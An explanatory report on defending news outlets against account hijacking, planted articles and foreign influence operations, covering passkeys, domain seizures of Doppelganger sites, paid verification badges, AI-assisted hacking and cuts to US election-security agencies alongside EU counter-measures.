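Passkeys and hardware security keys don't rely on the editor's judgement. When the editor sets one up, the device creates two linked keys, sends the public one to Facebook and keeps the private one. At each login, Facebook sends a new random number, which the device signs with the private key. The device signs only for the web address where the editor registered the key, so even a perfect copy of the login page at another address can't obtain a signature that Facebook would accept.

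Security keys have an unusually good record against phishing. According to an older figure from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had fallen for a phishing attack on a work account since early 2017, because Google required the keys. The Alliance also cites sophisticated phishing attacks on two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Only Cloudflare, where the whole company used keys, prevented a full attack. Neither case is a controlled experiment and the Alliance promotes the technology, but the way the keys work gives good reason to expect such results.

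A strong login helps little if an intruder can bypass it by posing as an owner who has lost access. The FIDO Alliance (2025) therefore advises companies to strengthen account recovery along with login. The intruder in the SEC case got in through the phone number linked to the account, and a passkey would not have helped if the account still accepted a text message to that number instead.

Newsrooms have another problem, which is that many people share one account. Suppose 12 people can post to the *Gazette*'s page, and each has a 3 per cent chance a year of falling for a phishing email. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31 per cent. Limiting access to three people cuts this to 9 per cent and costs almost nothing.

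The *Gazette* also depends on its suppliers' security. The BBC could not have prevented the hijacking in the UAE, because the hackers broke into the streaming service that carried its channel. Anthropic describes criminals who breached one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An intruder with similar access to a company that sends news alerts could publish under many outlets' names at once.

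Separating systems limits the damage from a hack. The hackers who posted a false story on the Czech News Agency's public website never got it onto the separate service that newsrooms copy from. There don't seem to be any figures on how much such precautions reduce takeovers of broadcasters, although there are figures for login protections.

### A second channel for corrections

Owners who lose control of a channel need another way to reach its audience that the intruders don't control. The SEC's chair used a personal account, and Ukraine's air force used Telegram while the sirens and a separate city app kept working. If the same password, employee or supplier gives access to both channels, the owner can lose both in one intrusion.

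The audience also has to know about the second channel in advance. Otherwise, if an unfamiliar account warns that hackers have taken over the *Gazette*'s page, readers can't tell whether the operators sent the warning. The Port Ellery council, for example, could print its text-message number on every polling card.

In the earlier example, a false report of a gas leak kept 400 voters at home in the last hour of voting. If a text message correcting the report reached 70 per cent of them in time and half of those then went to vote, 260 would still stay home. Nobody measured how many people saw the corrections in the SEC and Air Alert cases, so the real percentages could be much higher or lower.

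### Checking who wrote the article

Good English used to be weak evidence that a contributor was genuine, but because of AI it no longer is. A video call is also weaker evidence than it used to be, for the same reason. An editor could ask for something harder to fake, such as a reference from an editor the *Gazette* already knows, a call through an employer's public switchboard, or a bank account in the writer's name. A bank account ties a writer to a real identity, as the fee for the Indian voice-cloning service did.

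Outlets would catch more fakes if they shared their suspicions. Suppose an invented freelancer approaches 12 outlets, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing. If they all share their suspicions, there is a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that at least one will notice and warn the rest. But one editor's wrong guess could also shut a real freelancer out of all 12.

Identity checks would have done less against Dark Clark, the Russian operation that hired real researchers in Latin America. An editor would have had to ask who was paying the researchers. Schools in Lima could have checked the forged email by calling the education authority on a number they already had.

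An outlet can retract a planted article after publishing it. Middle East Monitor took down the invented authors' pages, which stops new readers from finding them but doesn't inform earlier readers that the authors were fake. A notice at the article's old address would at least reach people who follow an old link, and perhaps chatbots that search the web. It is unknown how many readers of any planted article later learned that its author didn't exist.

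### Seized addresses

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains used by the Russian operation Doppelganger. Some, such as washingtonpost.pm, imitated real outlets, and others carried the operation's own brands. The department made two arguments that did not depend on whether the articles were true. It said that the operators had used the domains on behalf of people and companies under sanctions, which made the payments for the domains money laundering, and that the copied sites infringed registered trademarks.

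In one such seizure, described by Corporate Compliance Insights, a court ordered the registries and registrars, the companies that manage and sell web addresses, to lock each domain, and the Justice Department redirected visitors to a notice of the seizure. The operators had no warning. The method depends on registries that cooperate with American courts. In that case, all but two were in the United States, with one in Palau and one in Finland.

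The US government's case for seizing Doppelganger websites took a 277-page affidavit, but the operation recovered almost immediately. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified 12 replacement sites, most of them online within 24 hours. They had nearly the same names as the seized sites, with endings such as .cc and .so, and some of the domains were registered within seconds of each other. The operators moved old articles to the new sites and kept publishing at about the same rate.

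An operation can keep publishing at the same rate and still lose readers. DFRLab found no evidence of widespread sharing or engagement on social media, and noted that X had suspended many of the accounts linked to the sites. The operation used advertisements, influencers and fake profiles to bring people to its sites. Removing those stops them from bringing in readers, whereas seizing a domain mainly breaks old links. There is no count of readers before and after the seizures, so even that modest effect is uncertain.

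The replacement sites that DFRLab names all used the operation's own brands. The seizures may therefore have worked better against copies of real newspapers, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

### Badges for sale

Verification badges are meant to help people tell a real account from a copy. Their value depends on how much harder they are for impostors to get than for real accounts. Suppose 90 per cent of real news outlets have one. If only 1 per cent of impostors do, seeing a badge multiplies the odds that an account is genuine by 90. If anyone can buy a badge and 60 per cent of impostors do, seeing one multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

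The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that any user could buy X's blue checkmark without X verifying who they were. The European Commission ruled in December 2025 that this was deceptive. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the Commission thought the badge increased users' exposure to scams, including impersonation fraud. The €120 million fine also covered two other breaches.

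The hoaxer who posted the AI-generated picture of the Pentagon had a blue check, so the problem is not limited to scams. But strict badge requirements have a drawback too, because a hijacked account usually keeps its badge. The more people trust badges, the more an intruder gains by stealing an account with one.

### Networks that come back

When a platform removes fake accounts, their operators lose followers and the time spent gaining them. Suppose each of the Port Ellery accounts gains 50 followers a week and any replacement starts from zero. An account removed within four weeks would have at most 200 followers, while one that lasted a year would have 2,600. How quickly a platform removes accounts therefore matters more than how many it removes.

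Removing accounts works less well where they don't need followers. TikTok's recommendations probably generated nearly all the plays for the deepfaked influencers in Canada, so a replacement account might do almost as well as the original. TikTok would have to recognise the operators' habits and stop recommending their new accounts.

Operators do return after their accounts are removed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has a chapter on the "recidivist" operation Stop News. AI can also make replacement accounts easier to run. In June 2026 OpenAI described users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

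Unlike removal, public exposure can warn the people an operation needs, such as editors, freelancers and scholars. It doesn't necessarily make the operators stop. Fortune reports that after OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, the institute issued a statement defending itself as a legitimate think tank. Its website was online by February 2025 but published nothing until that October. If the operators spent those months building up the institute's credentials, the damage to its name set them back far more than losing the web address would have.

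Exposure can also misdirect attention. DFRLab calls Doppelganger a "lightning rod" that draws the attention of researchers and officials while the Kremlin probably attempts more covert work elsewhere.

### AI and the cost of breaking in

Nimmo and Hutchins wrote in 2023 that spies were the main culprits in takeovers, but that may change. In its September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic found that AI has narrowed the gap in skill and labour between state hackers and lone operators. A state espionage operator, various criminals and a single activist each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The activist targeted European political parties, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

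Anthropic says these cases are its most notable ones and aren't typical. They mostly involve stolen data, so they aren't evidence that newsroom hijackings have become more common. But if AI lets attackers try ten times as many accounts, and better login security cuts their success rate by three-quarters, there will still be 2.5 times as many takeovers.

Realistic fakes may also make channels harder to protect, since a cloned voice could persuade a help desk to reset an editor's login. Small outlets would probably suffer most, because they used to be safe partly because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time. The *Gazette*, for example, may have no security staff.

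### Fewer warnings from Washington

Intelligence agencies can sometimes expose an operation before platforms or journalists can. On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, three agencies announced that Russian actors had made a video falsely showing people who claimed to be from Haiti voting illegally in Georgia. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024) published the statement jointly with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

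The second Trump administration has cut back all three bodies' work on foreign influence. NPR (2025) reported in February that CISA had put its staff who countered foreign disinformation on leave, along with ten regional election security advisers. The attorney general also ended an FBI task force on foreign influence, which, according to Lawfare, had occasionally passed information to social media platforms to use if they chose.

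Later that year Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had created in 2022. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference. The Brennan Center says the director's office has since divided many of the influence center's duties among other offices.

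In 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). Gabbard's office did name two officials to coordinate intelligence on election threats, and a spokesperson said its briefings matched those of earlier election years. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat quoted in The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*, asked how any findings would reach local officials when CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce.

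CISA published an election security plan 40 days before the November midterms. It named no specific threats from Russia, China or Iran that year, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private security testing. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state said some of CISA's help had never stopped.

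On the eve of the midterms, the New York Times reported that CISA would be largely absent on election day (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). In earlier federal elections, the agency had run a war room to exchange information with state and local officials. CNN found that the channels for warning those officials were at their weakest since 2016 (cited in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

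It is hard to say what difference this made. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* says too many things affect voters to isolate the effect of one influence operation, and the effect of a missing warning is even harder to isolate. An effect is most likely in local races. The Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee told The Record that foreign adversaries could have "significant influence" at the district or state level.

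### What Europe does instead

The European Union has been adding institutions while the United States removes them. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), detected 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels. EEAS (2026) reports that operators used AI in one incident in four. It proposes a "deterrence playbook" that uses sanctions, police work and platform regulation against the intermediaries and service providers that operators depend on. These are better targets than single domains, because a hosting company or a payment route is harder to replace. But the EEAS could attribute only 35 per cent of the incidents to Russia or China, and it is hard to impose sanctions on an unknown operator.

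*The European Democracy Shield* (Bentzen, 2026) describes a wider set of EU proposals from November 2025, including a new European Centre for Democratic Resilience. The centre, which began work in February 2026, is a voluntary hub where member states share expertise and plan for threats to elections (European Commission, *The new European Centre for Democratic Resilience starts its work*, 2026).

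There is little evidence yet that any of this changes what people believe. In a review of its work in 2025, EEAS (2026) reports that its website exposing disinformation reached over 40 million users, and describes its monitoring, training and publicity before Moldova's parliamentary election. The review shows how active the service was, but measuring its effect on beliefs would require comparing Moldovans who saw the warnings with similar people who didn't.

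### Willing channels and unknown writers

Better security can't help when the owner of a channel wants to carry the message. A state can put whatever it likes on its own broadcaster. Other countries can sanction the broadcaster or block it within their borders, but it keeps its audience at home and often elsewhere. Harabin and Marček shared the Slovak recording from their own accounts, so requiring a passkey to log in wouldn't have stopped them. Secure channels also do little about followers who already expect a rigged election and are glad to have that belief confirmed.

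Tighter checks also turn away honest writers. Suppose the *Gazette* receives 500 articles from strangers in a year, ten of them from invented people. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine writers turns away about 25 honest people, or about three for each fake it stops. Refugees, dissidents and first-time authors will be rejected more often than others, because they are less likely to have references, an employer the paper can phone or a bank account in the right name.

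Governments that protect channels may also gain influence over what people say on them. Republicans defended the cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center by arguing that its work had suppressed conservatives' speech. The European Conservative's *EU Creates New Body To Police ‘Disinformation’ Across the Bloc* objects that the new centre lets Brussels decide what counts as disinformation. The centre is a voluntary hub and has less power than that headline implies. But the EEAS defines foreign manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that could harm "values, procedures and political processes", and a government could stretch that definition to cover its opponents.

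The measures that carry the least risk of this kind depend on who is speaking rather than what they say. A court can establish that washingtonpost.pm doesn't belong to the *Washington Post* without ruling on any of the site's articles. Such measures are harder to apply to people who hide their names for good reasons. If "Anna" were a real harbour clerk with a real memo, the *Gazette* could confirm her identity privately and use a false name for her in the story. But a clerk afraid of losing her job might not trust even the editor with her real name.
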